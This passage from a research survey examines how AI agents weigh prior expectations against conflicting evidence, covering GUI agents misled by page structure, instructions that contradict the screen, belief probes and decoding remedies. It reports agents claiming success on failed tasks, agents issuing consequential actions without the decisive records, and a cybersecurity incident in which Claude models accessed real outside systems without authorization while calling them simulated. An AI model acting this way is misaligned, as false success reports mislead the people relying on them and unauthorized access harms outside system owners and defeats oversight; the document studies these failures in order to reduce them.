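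- The instruction. A request to "cancel the second refund" assumes that there are two.
- Expectation, which can come from training (refund buttons normally issue refunds) or from the agent's memory of what it just clicked.

In an example from *TimeWarp* (2026), one heading appears as an HTML tag in the DOM, as the line "heading 'HomePage'" in the accessibility tree, and as large type in the screenshot. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) explains that the raw DOM is too long on realistic websites and that accessibility trees have gaps, so designers often combine the tree with screenshots.

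The screenshot and the page's structure can disagree because the page changed after the software captured one of them. Even a fresh screenshot may soon be out of date. According to *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026), most agents choose each action from what they observed before or as they started reasoning, and don't update the decision if the screen changes meanwhile. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) attributes 88 of 335 failures to evidence that didn't match the live screen. One desktop agent's tool always reported a 1920 × 1080 pixel screen, whatever the real size.

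### When the page's text contradicts the screenshot

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?*, tested whether models follow the screenshot or the interface's underlying structure when the two conflict. They built 735 probes, each a question about one element of a real web, mobile or desktop screen. In the main test, they changed the structure but not the screenshot. For example, a highlighted control read "Reservations" on the screen, but the edited DOM gave its text as "Budget Truck". The model chose between the two values, and the value on the screen counted as correct.

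A model that answers "Budget Truck" may have been unable to read the screen, so the researchers also asked each question with only the screenshot. Their *Perception-Fusion Gap* covers the set C of probes that the model answered correctly that way:

PFG = (1 ÷ |C|) × Σ 1[ŷᵢ = bᵢ], summed over the probes i in C

Here ŷᵢ is the model's answer when it has both sources, bᵢ is the false value in the structure, and 1[…] equals 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model reads 90 of 100 screens correctly. With the conflicting structure added, it gives the false value on 45 of those 90 and on 8 of the other 10. The gap is 45/90, or 50%, although the model gives the false value on 53% of all 100 screens.

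The table gives results for the 120 probes about text on web pages.

| Model | Correct from the screenshot alone (%) | Followed the false structure (%) | Perception-Fusion Gap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 93 | 55 | 51 |
| GPT-4o | 92 | 72 | 69 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 90 | 61 | 57 |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 92 | 51 | 45 |
| InternVL3-8B | 89 | 79 | 75 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86 | 41 | 30 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 85 | 77 | 71 |

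The models therefore lost 30% to 75% of their correct readings. The gap hardly changed when the researchers counted only probes that a model could also answer from a tight crop of the control, so it doesn't come from models guessing the text from the rest of the page. Models relied more on the screenshot for icons and switches on mobile screens, where five of the seven followed it on 80% to 98% of probes.

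Two people who saw both the screenshot and the false structure followed the structure only 3% of the time on a mix of web, mobile and desktop probes. But they were asked to pick the value on the screen, while the models' prompt didn't say which source had authority. When the researchers told GPT-5.4 that the screenshot had authority, its gap fell from 51% to 5%.

An agent can reasonably follow the structure over the screenshot if the structure is usually right. Suppose the agent misreads 10% of controls in screenshots and the structure is wrong for 1%, independently. Out of 10,000 controls, only the agent's reading is wrong for 990 and only the structure is wrong for 90, so the structure is right in 92% of disagreements. If the structure is instead out of date half the time, as it might be for a share price, the agent's reading is right in 90% of disagreements.

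Results from real pages suggest that models don't adjust enough for this. Zhang and colleagues collected 225 disagreements between the DOM and the screen from 38 unedited live websites, and scored the 182 whose on-screen value both annotators could confirm. When the DOM held a description that differed from the visible text, the four open models followed it at most 8% of the time. When it held an earlier value of the same clock, counter or price, they followed it 38% to 88% of the time. The second group has only 42 cases from 11 sites, and the researchers produced them by waiting between capturing the DOM and taking the screenshot, so an agent with a shorter delay would encounter fewer such cases.

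Structures can also list elements that aren't on the screen. Two people confirmed that an element was absent in each of 114 mobile cases. Three of the open models said it was visible in 75% to 99% of these cases. Qwen3-VL-30B did so in only 19%, although it was among the models most easily misled about text.

### What the study shows about trained expectation

These conflicts are between pixels and supplied text, so they don't show what a model does when a screen contradicts what it learned to expect in training. The false values on web pages were other strings from the same page, and a model would have little reason from its training to expect "Budget Truck" over "Reservations".

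The paper defines a no-evidence condition, with the control hidden and the structure removed, but reports no result for it. The closest test removed the structure and blurred the control until it was unreadable. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B then chose correctly 54% and 59% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, so they could infer little about the answer from their training and the rest of the page. Providing a correct structure while the control was still unreadable raised these figures to 95% and 100%.

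### From a false label to a wrong click

Zhang and colleagues next asked three open models to click an element with a given label on Android screens and simple web pages. They swapped the text of two elements in the structure but left the screenshot and the elements' positions unchanged. The models clicked the wrong element in 91% to 100% of cases, compared with at most 5% when the screenshot and structure agreed.

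Much of this error depends on how the agent has to express a click. Many agents pick an entry from a numbered list of elements, which ties the action to the list's text. The researchers varied this format for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the Android screens:

| How the agent names its target | Followed the false text (%) | Wrong clicks without a conflict (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Screen coordinates | 11 | 43 |
| Element ID | 64 | 12 |
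| Number in the list | 90 | 4 |
| Text label | 98 | 2 |

Coordinates protected the agent from false labels but made it much less accurate on ordinary screens. They did not protect it from an element that existed only in the list. When asked to click that element, the agent chose its position in 84% of cases.

Agents rarely recovered from a wrong first click in longer tasks. The team ran 62 web episodes per model, each up to six clicks long, and falsified the structure only at the first step. When a model's first click followed the false text, it recovered in 41% to 63% of one-step tasks, but in at most 3% of tasks that normally needed two or more steps. The low figure doesn't prove that the agents went on believing the false label, because nearly half the episodes involved clicking buttons in a set order, and a wrong first click may have made some of those episodes impossible to complete.

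### Three remedies and a baseline

The researchers then compared three remedies with an undefended agent. (The paper counts the undefended agent as one of four mitigations.)

- A prompt tells the model to give priority to the screenshot.
- A certificate check crops the chosen element, asks a model whether the crop shows the target, and refuses the click if it doesn't.
- The consistency gate makes the same check, but after a failure it searches the other elements for one whose picture shows the target.

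The table gives ranges over four open models on the web tasks with swapped labels. Refusals count as failures to click the right element.

| Remedy | Clicked the falsely labeled element (%) | Failed to click the right element (%) | Extra model queries per click |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93–98 | 96–100 | 0 |
| Prompt | 92–97 | 95–100 | 0 |
| Certificate check | 22–38 | 96–100 | 1 |
| Consistency gate | 28–43 | 56–75 | 1.8–2.0 |

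The certificate check mostly turned wrong clicks into refusals. Only the consistency gate also increased task completion, and it still failed in more than half of the conflicts. On the more crowded Android screens, the failure rate with the gate ranged from 68% to 94%, and each click needed 3.3 to 5.5 extra queries. The gate relies on the positions given in the structure, so it wouldn't catch an element whose listed position is wrong.

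The prompt failed here, even though it had worked so well for GPT-5.4's answers. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the numbered list, since the model must still use text to find its target in the list. That is plausible, but the two tests also used different models.

### Instructions that don't fit the screen

A user can also ask for something that the screen rules out. Huang, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?*, took screenshots and instructions from three collections of Android tasks and had other models rewrite the instructions to create a conflict. Some of the new instructions contradicted themselves, while others contradicted the screen, such as a request to add the second product to the cart when the page showed only one. People checked the rewrites. The correct response was always to stop and report failure.

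The table shows success rates, in percent, for six of the ten models tested. The last three columns cover only instructions that contradicted the screen. ConflictGuard is the team's remedy.

| Model | Ordinary instructions | Conflict, no remedy | Conflict, with a prompt to check | Conflict, with ConflictGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.2 | 1.1 | 48.4 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.7 | 11.5 | 42.2 | – |
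| Qwen3-VL-32B | 77.4 | 7.4 | 36.6 | 71.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 74.2 | 13.2 | 42.2 | 71.2 |
| UI-Venus-1.5-8B | 74.6 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 66.6 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 77.6 | 5.0 | 23.6 | 42.8 |

Without a remedy, the ten models still took the original type of action, such as a click, in 67% to 83% of these conflicts. Some agents did so even after noticing the problem. In one longer task, the user wanted a canvas of 1024 × 1024 pixels. Qwen3-VL-8B observed that no option had that label, then clicked the square option, which was 1920 × 1920.

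Only some of these actions are harmful mistakes. In one task, the user asks for the red Aqua Mail icon, but the icon is blue. Most users would probably want the agent to open the app anyway. In another, the user asks for an item under $500, but the only one costs $842.03, and stopping is clearly better. The scoring treats both cases alike and gives no credit to an agent that acts and mentions the discrepancy.

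ConflictGuard prompts the model to check the instruction and then edits its activations, without retraining it. Minder and colleagues edited activations in a similar way to control whether a model relied on context or memory. ConflictGuard measures how closely the activations match a direction that separates conflicting instructions from ordinary ones. If the match exceeds a threshold, it adds a second direction that pushes the model towards stopping. Across five open models, average success on ordinary instructions fell only from 75.8% to 73.2%. The method needs access to activations, so the researchers couldn't apply it to GPT-5 or Claude.

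UI-Venus can also stop too early. In an example the paper presents as a success, a pop-up covered the tab the user wanted. UI-Venus planned to close the pop-up and continue, but ended the task instead.

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on 3,200 examples for comparison. Its success rate rose from 9.6% to 88.9% on instructions that contradicted themselves, but only from 13.2% to 48.6% on instructions that contradicted the screen. In 50 longer tasks where the conflict emerged after several steps, the trained model succeeded 2% of the time, no better than before training, while ConflictGuard succeeded 36% of the time. The training seems to have taught the model to spot contradictory wording more than to check the screen.

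### Switches that are already on

A request to turn on notifications suggests that they are off. If they are already on, clicking the switch turns them off. *See, Think, Act* (Wu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 8,184 phone instructions, half of which asked for a state the switch already had.

When no change was needed, six open models still chose to click in 21% to 64% of cases. Many of these clicks would have missed the switch, but in 6% to 29% of cases the models clicked the switch itself. The same models clicked 94% to 99% of the time when a change was needed, so they made some use of the switch's state but were strongly biased towards clicking. This may reflect a trained expectation that instructions call for action, difficulty seeing small switches, or both. The test doesn't separate the two explanations.

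The researchers then trained four of the models to state the current setting, state the requested one and compare them. The rate of unneeded clicks fell to 2.5–3.7%. Prompting for the same steps helped less, leaving the rate at 24–50%. The trained models' scores probably overstate their accuracy. A manual check found that only 91% of the labels for the switches' states were correct, so a model that read every switch perfectly would disagree with the labels more often than these models did. The trained models may have learned some of the labelers' mistakes.

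### Reporting a success that didn't happen

The shop's agent may click "Refund" and report success because clicking usually works. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* describes a browser agent that reported changing a switch that had not changed. *GUI vs. CLI* (2026) found that some agents completed a plausible series of clicks and reported success without checking the saved result.

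*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati et al., 2026) measured how reliably an agent reported its own success on 361 desktop tasks, with no planted evidence. The agent failed 71 tasks, claimed success in 64 of those, and never reported a failure. In one of the 64 runs, it wrote that it should declare the task infeasible but ended with "done". Overall, its claims of success were right 81% of the time. These figures show that the reports were unreliable, but not whether the final screen contradicted them.

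In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) introduced website faults, such as ignored clicks and errors, into 519 tasks. Six agents that read the page as text declared many of these runs finished, but 54% to 85% of those runs had failed. The faults lowered the agents' success rates by 18 to 28 percentage points, compared with 10 points for people on their first attempt at a subset of the tasks.

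The agents' expectations can't explain all of these errors, because some of the websites gave false evidence. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a return, received a forged success response and stopped without checking the order's status. It accepted a false result, as the agents with corrupted search tools did. Forged responses occurred in 16% of the agents' runs, and 70% of those runs failed. Clicks that the website ignored are a better test of expectation, but the researchers grouped them with false "Saved" messages when reporting results by the type of recovery needed.

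An unchanged screen doesn't always mean that an action failed, either. *Reflection with Action-Induced Visual Differences for Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) uses a prompt that gives the example of choosing a color before drawing, which may change nothing visible, and allows the model to assume that the click worked. The prompt also includes a text description of what changed and an instruction to "absolutely trust the text" over the screenshots, so a model that followed it would accept any mistake in the description.

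*Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (2026) treats misreading the screen and assuming that a failed action worked as separate errors, but telling them apart in a given run requires knowing what the agent expected. The agent in *Don't Act Blindly* (2026) writes down the change it expects from each action, then checks whether it happened. Researchers could make one of its clicks fail silently, such as one meant to issue a refund, then show the resulting screen to both the agent and a fresh copy of the model that doesn't know about the click. If only the agent reported that the refund had been issued, its expectation would be the likely cause.

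## How a wrong belief persists and turns into action

The shop's agent looks up the return period and gets a result of 14 days from the database. Four steps must then succeed for that result to prevent a wrong refund, and a run can fail at any of them.

| Step | How it can break |
|---|---|
| The tool returns the evidence | The agent issues the refund without looking up the policy, or the lookup finds nothing |
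| The agent notices the evidence | The 14 is in the context, but the agent's reasoning never refers to it |
| The evidence changes the belief | The agent mentions the 14 but decides that it applies to another product |
| The belief changes the next action | The agent accepts the 14-day limit and issues the refund anyway |

The coding agents that dismissed failing tests without checking them failed at the third step of the chain. The models that noticed a tool result was false but reported it without a warning failed at the fourth. One failure can ruin a task, since agents that clicked the wrong element on a mislabeled screen rarely recovered in multi-step tasks.

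### Acting without the decisive record

In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents gather the evidence for an action before taking it. In 131 of their tasks, the agent should take one consequential action, such as refunding a duplicate charge, but only after looking up the facts that justify it. A program checks the record of tool calls, so an agent fails if it refunds the right charge without first looking up those facts.

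The researchers tested five models, each in two harnesses. In runs where the agent acted, it did so before finishing the required lookups 37% to 67% of the time, depending on the model and harness. When it finished the lookups first, it completed the task correctly at least 93% of the time in nine of the ten model-harness combinations. The agents' main weakness was therefore acting before they had all the evidence.

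The team then changed the evidence in 43 of these tasks for three models: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Flash. When the team made one decisive record unavailable, the agents still acted in 47% to 54% of runs, a drop of 37 to 45 percentage points. For 22 of the tasks, the team also made a version in which an altered field ruled out the action. This reduced the share of runs in which the agents acted by 55 to 70 percentage points.

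The two figures cover different sets of tasks, so the larger drop doesn't prove that agents respond more to a contradiction than to a gap. When the researchers tested both changes on the same tasks in another harness, DeepSeek and GLM acted about a quarter of the time with either one.

A missing record is often evidence that a request is invalid, so acting without the record can be a mistake even if most requests are valid. Suppose 95% of refund requests are valid, and the record exists for 99% of valid requests and half of invalid ones. If the lookup finds no record, the probability that the request is valid falls from 95% to about 28%.

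The agents may not have noticed that the record was missing. In 65 of the 66 runs where they acted without it, they had called the tool that normally supplied it, but they may have asked for something else. Lin and colleagues therefore gave the agents the relevant tool responses directly, with the decisive record still missing. The agents acted in 30% to 42% of these runs, and only Qwen's decrease was clearly larger than chance. Some of the breaks therefore seem to occur after the agents have received the evidence, or responses that lack it. Warning the agents that missing evidence doesn't imply safety made no clear difference.

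Surprisingly, the agents acted in only 14% to 23% of runs when the user falsely said that someone had already checked the missing record and found it satisfactory. The claim may have drawn their attention to the missing record, but the study didn't test this explanation.

### Belief inertia in a simulated household

Tool calls show what information an agent had, but not what it believed. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) tried to measure belief directly in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulator. Agents there do tasks such as putting a clean apple in the fridge, and read what happened after each action. To illustrate a wrong belief, the paper describes an agent that sees a knife on a table, then reasons that it still needs to find one.

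To probe a belief, the researchers add a yes-or-no question to the agent's history, such as "Is the key currently in the box?" They then read the model's scores (logits) for "yes" and "no" as the next word, and calculate

β = [yes − no, with the history] − [yes − no, without the history]

A = y × β

Subtracting the second bracket removes any general tendency to answer "yes" or "no" to that question. y is +1 if the true answer is "yes" and −1 if it is "no", so a positive A counts as a correct belief. Suppose the key is in the box, so y is +1, and the scores for "yes" and "no" are 2 and 5 with the history and 3 and 4 without it. Then β is −3 − (−1) = −2, and A is also −2, which counts as a wrong belief.

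Wang and colleagues collected 100 cases in which a trained agent's reasoning had ignored a new observation. They probed the relevant belief at three points:

1. Before the action that led to the observation, A was close to zero, so the agent had no strong view.
2. After the action but before its result, A was clearly negative. The agent had formed a confident and false expectation.
3. After the agent had read the result, A rose slightly but stayed negative.

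The researchers call this persistence *belief inertia*. The prior came from the agent's own expectation of what its action would do, much as a browser agent may expect that a click has worked. When they kept only the last two turns of the history, 95% of the cases still showed inertia, so a long, crowded context doesn't explain it.

The team also followed the neglected observation with a description of the household's true state. A became positive, and the agents completed more of the tasks. The agents could therefore act on the right information once the prompt stated it plainly.

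### Whether the probe reveals the belief behind the action

In a separate check of 100 cases, the probe's output matched what the agent wrote next for 96% of the thoughts that implied "no" and 92% of those that implied "yes". This is good evidence that the probe predicts the agent's stated reasoning, but that reasoning may not determine the action.

The researchers' choice of cases also limits the finding. They selected runs in which the next thought ignored the observation, so a probe that predicts the next thought would nearly always find a wrong belief at the third point. The second reading is more informative because it shows that the false expectation was there before the observation arrived.

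The formula can also count a belief as correct when the model still gives the wrong answer. If the scores in the key example were 4 for "yes" and 4.5 for "no" with the history, β would be −0.5 − (−1) = +0.5, but the model would still answer "no". A positive β shows only that the history moved the model towards the truth.

The correction test comes closer to showing causation, because changing the text changed both the probe's answer and the agent's success. But the added description also repeated the fact at the end of the context, so it may have worked because it was recent and clearly worded, without changing any lasting belief.

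### Writing down the expectation and the result

Wang and colleagues propose a remedy called Estimate-Verify-Update (EVU). At each step, the agent writes what it expected to happen, compares this with the observation, and revises a short description of the household. That description replaces most of the earlier history.

The table shows percentage success rates on types of tasks the agents had not seen in training. VirtualHome is another household simulator, and ScienceWorld simulates school science experiments.

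| Agent | ALFWorld | VirtualHome | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, prompting only | 47.6 → 49.8 | 12.8 → 13.6 | 57.8 → 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained on expert runs | 50.7 → 56.7 | 20.0 → 34.4 | 13.7 → 45.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained with reinforcement learning | 70.8 → 79.1 | 24.8 → 36.0 | 52.8 → 70.8 |

Success rose in all 54 comparisons in the study, by about 3 points on average with prompting and by more than 10 with training. The prompting gains are small, since a gain of 2.2 points on ALFWorld's 134 unseen tasks means completing about three more tasks.

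Extra reasoning doesn't seem to explain the benefit. DeepSeek scored 46.3% on ALFWorld when the researchers told it to reflect several times, which used more tokens than EVU. Shortening the history doesn't fully explain the benefit either, since EVU scored 4 to 6 points higher on ScienceWorld than a method that only summarizes the history.

In the published prompts, the agent writes its "estimate" after it has seen the observation, so it can adjust its stated expectation to fit. Asking for the estimate before running the action would be a stricter test of whether comparing expectation with observation itself corrects the belief.

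### Correct judgments that don't change the next action

An agent can also judge the evidence correctly and carry on as before. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents a search tool, a limit of eight actions, and questions that required two facts. In some runs the search tool had failed, and every result was an unrelated paragraph. After each result, the researchers asked the agent whether the result was useful or useless. They asked in a separate copy of the conversation so the question couldn't influence the run.

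The agents called the failed tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Yet after five such judgments in a row, most agents (five of seven) rarely stopped searching to answer, doing so on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this point on 284 questions and answered only one. When the harness forced it to answer at that point, it was right on 114.

Persistence can be sensible, because a new query may work and a failed tool may recover. The basic prompt also didn't mention the limit on actions or say that an unanswered question counted as wrong. The researchers therefore asked the agents how likely they were to succeed if they continued and if they answered immediately. When its own estimates favored answering, Llama 3.1 8B did so 5% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 11% of the time, so these two models usually did not act on their stated beliefs.

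Zhang and colleagues compared runs at the same step to check what the decision to stop depended on. An agent that acts on its judgments should be more likely to stop if every result so far has been useless than if an earlier one was useful. All four open models without special search training were instead 2 to 11 points more likely to stop if an earlier result was useful. This is partly reasonable, because an agent with a useful result may have good reason to answer. But a separate analysis of the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models also found that further useless results did not make them more likely to stop.

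The researchers then changed what the agents knew and who made the decision:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| The prompt allows answers from memory | Qwen3-8B stopped too soon. It answered before any real result on 55% of questions where the search would have recovered after three failures |
| The prompt states the limit and counts down | The smaller models mostly waited for the last action. With 16 actions allowed, they waited for the sixteenth |
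| The harness shows a running count of useless results | Three smaller models still did not stop in response to the count |
| The harness allows only a final answer after five useless results in a row | Success with the failed tool rose for every model |

The last change works because software turns the agent's judgments into a decision. It needs a threshold that suits the tool, and it can end a search just before a slow source recovers. Without the rule, Claude Sonnet 5 was the only agent whose stopping depended partly on the evidence, but it still used up its actions on 45% of the questions where the rule would have stopped it.

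These failures differ from belief inertia because the agents had recognized that the results were useless. Probing the agents only about the results would have shown correct beliefs throughout.

### A belief in a simulation that survived the evidence

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during security tests. The prompts said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Two of the models, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model, kept describing the real internet as a simulation.

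This belief came from the prompt rather than from a fact learned in training. It was reasonable at first, since security tests normally use invented companies and isolated networks. Training may have made the belief easier to keep. Anthropic notes that many of its training environments are simulated, which may bias models towards assuming a simulation whenever they are unsure, but it found no single root cause.

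Even a reasonable prior should weaken as evidence against it accumulates. Suppose a model is 99.9% sure that it is in a simulation, and each new observation is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. If the observations are independent, ten of them lower the probability of a simulation to about 49%, and twenty lower it to about 0.1%. A very realistic simulation would produce similar observations, so each one might be much weaker evidence. But a model that treats every realistic detail as proof of a better simulation can never discover that it is wrong.

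Mythos 5 came close to this. Anthropic showed each tool output from the run to a separate copy of the model, and the copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the run, Mythos 5 clearly labeled the evidence as real at only 1% of its actions. This comparison exaggerates the gap because the copies had to answer the question, while the original model could ignore it and did so at 27% of its actions. At the other 72%, it described the outputs as part of the simulation.

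Mythos 5's stated belief also changed during the run. Researchers paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after committing to a harmful plan, it acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of answers. The figure was about 15% by action 250 and later fell to nearly zero, although the evidence of a real connection had grown. The figure jumped to about 40% after the harness condensed the context for the second time, so the stated belief may have depended partly on what the condensed context kept.

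Changing the model's stated belief often did not change its action. At one decision point, stronger evidence that the system was real raised the share of replays in which Mythos 5 wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of replays either way. An unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet did stop the original plan, though in 22% of replays the model then looked for a simulated way to carry it out.

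Even a 10% chance of causing harm may be reason enough for an agent to stop. When Mythos 5 admitted such a chance and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%. A reminder of which systems were in scope made it stop 90% of the time if the reminder was the latest message, but 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects that the model's own continued activity helped sustain both the plan and the belief.

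In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. In replays, adding more proof that the company was real hardly changed how often the model engaged with the company's system (67%, compared with 69%). A notice on the system that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and an explicit message from the operator reduced it to zero. Correcting a false belief therefore helps only if the action depends on that belief.

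The incidents also show how unreliable a model's own account of its beliefs can be. Anthropic first reported that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated, but later withdrew that claim as too strong. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when the question was described as private, compared with 13% otherwise. Tools that translate the model's activations into words found signs of "this is real" at 19% of the actions where its reasoning referred to a simulation. Those tools can invent explanations, so Anthropic treats this finding as weak evidence that the model privately doubted what it wrote.

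## Methods for choosing between the prior and the evidence

Suppose an agent's prior and its tool disagree on 100 questions, and the tool is right on 80 of them and the prior on the other 20. An agent that always follows the tool gets 80 right. Many remedies adjust how much a model relies on the evidence overall. If the agent follows the tool in a fraction f of conflicts, regardless of which source is right, it gets 80f + 20(1 − f) answers right, which never exceeds 80. An agent can do better if it follows the tool more often when the tool is right than when it is wrong. For example, if it follows the tool in 90% of the cases where the tool is right and 40% of those where it is wrong, it gets 72 + 12 = 84 right.

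The agent can beat the dial only if it responds differently to true and false results, and even then it may not. If the tool were right in 95 of the 100 conflicts, the same agent would get 88.5 right, fewer than the 95 it would get by always following the tool. It does better than always following the tool only if the tool is right in less than about 86% of conflicts. Developers therefore need to know how a method affects accuracy when the tool's results are correct as well as when they are false.

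### Context-aware decoding

Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, wanted models to stop ignoring documents. In their main example, a model answered that Argentina had won two World Cups, although the document in its prompt listed three wins. Their method, context-aware decoding, computes the scores (logits) for the next token twice, with and without the context, and combines them:

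new logit = (1 + α) × logit with context − α × logit without context

A larger α gives more weight to words that the context made more likely, and α = 0 gives ordinary decoding. In the shop example, suppose the logits are as follows:

| | 30 days (prior) | 14 days (context) |
|---|---|---|
| With context | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Without context | 3.0 | 0 |
| New logit, α = 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 |

The model now answers 14 days instead of 30. If these are the only two options, the probability of 14 days rises from 38% to 68%.

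The formula doesn't depend on whether the database is right, so 14 would win by the same margin if it were false. The formula can also penalize a firm prior. If the score for 30 days without context were 5.0 instead of 3.0, and nothing else changed, its new logit would fall from 1.5 to 0.5, whereas under Bayes' rule a firmer prior should be harder to displace.

The table combines results from Shi and colleagues with later ones from *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026). The questions come from Natural Questions, and each is paired with either the true passage or one containing a swapped name. Each cell shows the change from ordinary to context-aware decoding.

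| Model | Correct answer, true passage (%) | False name given, swapped passage (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 30B | 23.8 → 34.0 | 9.6 → 37.7 |
| FLAN-T5 11B | 85.5 → 82.5 | 73.0 → 77.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 67.4 → 51.0 | 47.2 → 56.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 58.8 → 52.6 | 45.6 → 48.1 |

Both papers count the false name as the correct answer because they test whether models follow the passage. If a tool had returned these passages, the last column would roughly measure how often each model adopts a false tool output, and the method would have nearly quadrupled that rate for LLaMA 30B. The method also improved LLaMA 30B's results on true passages, but it worsened those of the other three models.

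Strong settings can also damage the text. *Shaping the Document, Not the Model* (2026) found that in a fifth to a quarter of the method's apparent successes at α = 2, the planted name appeared inside mangled text.

### Detecting a conflict first

Context-aware decoding can even replace a correct answer that the context supports with a wrong one. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026) gives an example in which a model was asked who played Dumbledore after the first actor died. The model correctly answered Michael Gambon, which the context supported. Context-aware decoding and two adaptive versions of it changed the answer to Richard Harris, the first actor.

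Tao and Agrawal add a gate that chooses between the logits with and without context at each token. If the context barely changes the probabilities and the model is decisive without it, the gate uses the logits without context. Otherwise it uses the logits with context, unless the model is still undecided, in which case it blends the two. Blending was necessary for only 1% to 2% of tokens.

The gate protects much less against a misleading context. In a small test, Llama 3.1 8B answered 50% of questions correctly without context and 29% with a context that mentioned a plausible wrong value, such as a nearby year. The gate raised accuracy with the misleading context only to 31%. Such a context changes the probabilities greatly, and a large change leads the gate to use the context.

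Zhou and colleagues instead predict conflicts from the model's attention. For each attention head, they calculate

S = attention to the output ÷ (attention to the context + attention to the output)

using averages per token. A small classifier takes the scores from every head and predicts whether the context conflicts with the model's memory. If it predicts no conflict, the model decodes normally. If it predicts one, the method applies the context-aware formula with α reduced to α ÷ (1 + λŝ), where ŝ is the mean score and λ sets how much it matters. At the setting used in the tests (λ = 1), this can at most halve α.

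The paper calls S "contextual fidelity", but the formula as printed gives a higher score when the model attends more to its own output. The classifier can learn from the score either way. With the printed formula, however, the adjustment to α would weaken the correction when the model attends least to the context.

The classifier was right 84.7% of the time with Llama 2 7B on ConflictKG, a test set the team built from true and altered facts in Wikidata. The table shows the percentage of ConflictKG answers that matched the passage.

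| Model and method | Altered passage | True passage |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, ordinary decoding | 58.3 | 77.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, context-aware decoding | 66.1 | 70.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, conflict detection first | 73.8 | 85.0 |
| Mistral 7B, ordinary decoding | 56.4 | 75.9 |
| Mistral 7B, context-aware decoding | 49.7 | 22.9 |
| Mistral 7B, conflict detection first | 68.0 | 77.1 |

Detecting conflicts first avoided the losses on true passages. Llama 3 8B's gain on these passages presumably came from the ones that the classifier wrongly flagged as conflicts, since the rest were decoded normally. But the classifier predicts only whether the two sources disagree, and the method favors the context whenever it predicts a conflict. This would help the shop's agent follow a reliable database, but would also make it more likely to repeat an outdated row.

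### Letting the request set the direction

Someone who asks what a policy document says wants the model to follow it, while someone who asks for the true answer may not. Jin, Yang and Chen (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, use this difference in a method called Intent-Guided Decoding. It combines the token probabilities from the original prompt, from a prompt that says to follow the context, and from prompts without the context:

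p(final) ∝ p(original) × [p(context) ÷ p(memory)]^λ

A positive λ moves the answer toward the context, and a negative λ moves it toward memory. The sign of λ depends on the user's instruction and on whether the context or memory gives the more decisive probabilities. Its size depends on how strongly the two disagree and how reliable the favored side appears. One sign of reliability is whether three closed-book prompts give the same answer. If memory is much more confident in its answer, and the original prompt doesn't favor the context's answer, the method uses the memorized answer directly.

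The researchers told five open models that the context might be misleading. The table averages the models' results over six question sets. It also includes a rule from *To Trust or Not to Trust?* (2024) that uses confidence to choose between a model's own answer and its answer based on the context.

| Method | Correct, true context (%) | Correct, false context (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No context | 43.7 | 68.0 |
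| Ordinary decoding with context | 81.6 | 25.8 |
| Confidence rule | 55.9 | 57.2 |
| Intent-Guided Decoding | 78.0 | 59.6 |

The confidence rule and Intent-Guided Decoding did about equally well with false context, but with true context the rule lost 26 points and Intent-Guided Decoding lost less than 4. On these figures, Intent-Guided Decoding beats ordinary decoding if the context is false on more than about 10% of questions. The method doesn't eliminate the trade-off, because raising the maximum size of λ still improved results with false context and worsened them with true context.

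These averages come from questions that models could often answer correctly from memory. The shop's agent has no memory of this shop's policy, but three closed-book prompts could still all give the answer "30 days."

### Training with altered passages

Longpre and colleagues added passages with swapped answers to the training data, which teaches a model to rely on the passage. In *DisentQA*, Neeman, Aharoni and colleagues (2022) extended this by training T5 to give two answers, one from the passage and one from memory. If asked which country borders both Belarus and Romania and given a passage altered to name Brazil, the model should answer "Brazil" from the passage and "Ukraine" from memory. If the passage is empty or unrelated, the answer from the passage should be "unanswerable".

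Training a single-answer version on all these examples raised agreement with altered passages from 66.8% to 85.0%, while accuracy on true passages fell from 79.3% to 78.3%. The two-answer version did about as well. This training makes the model less likely to discard correct results but also teaches it to repeat false ones. The two-answer version at least makes the disagreement visible, although its memory answer may not be independent of the passage. In one example, changing a name in the passage changed the memory answer from Scott Disick to Kanye West.

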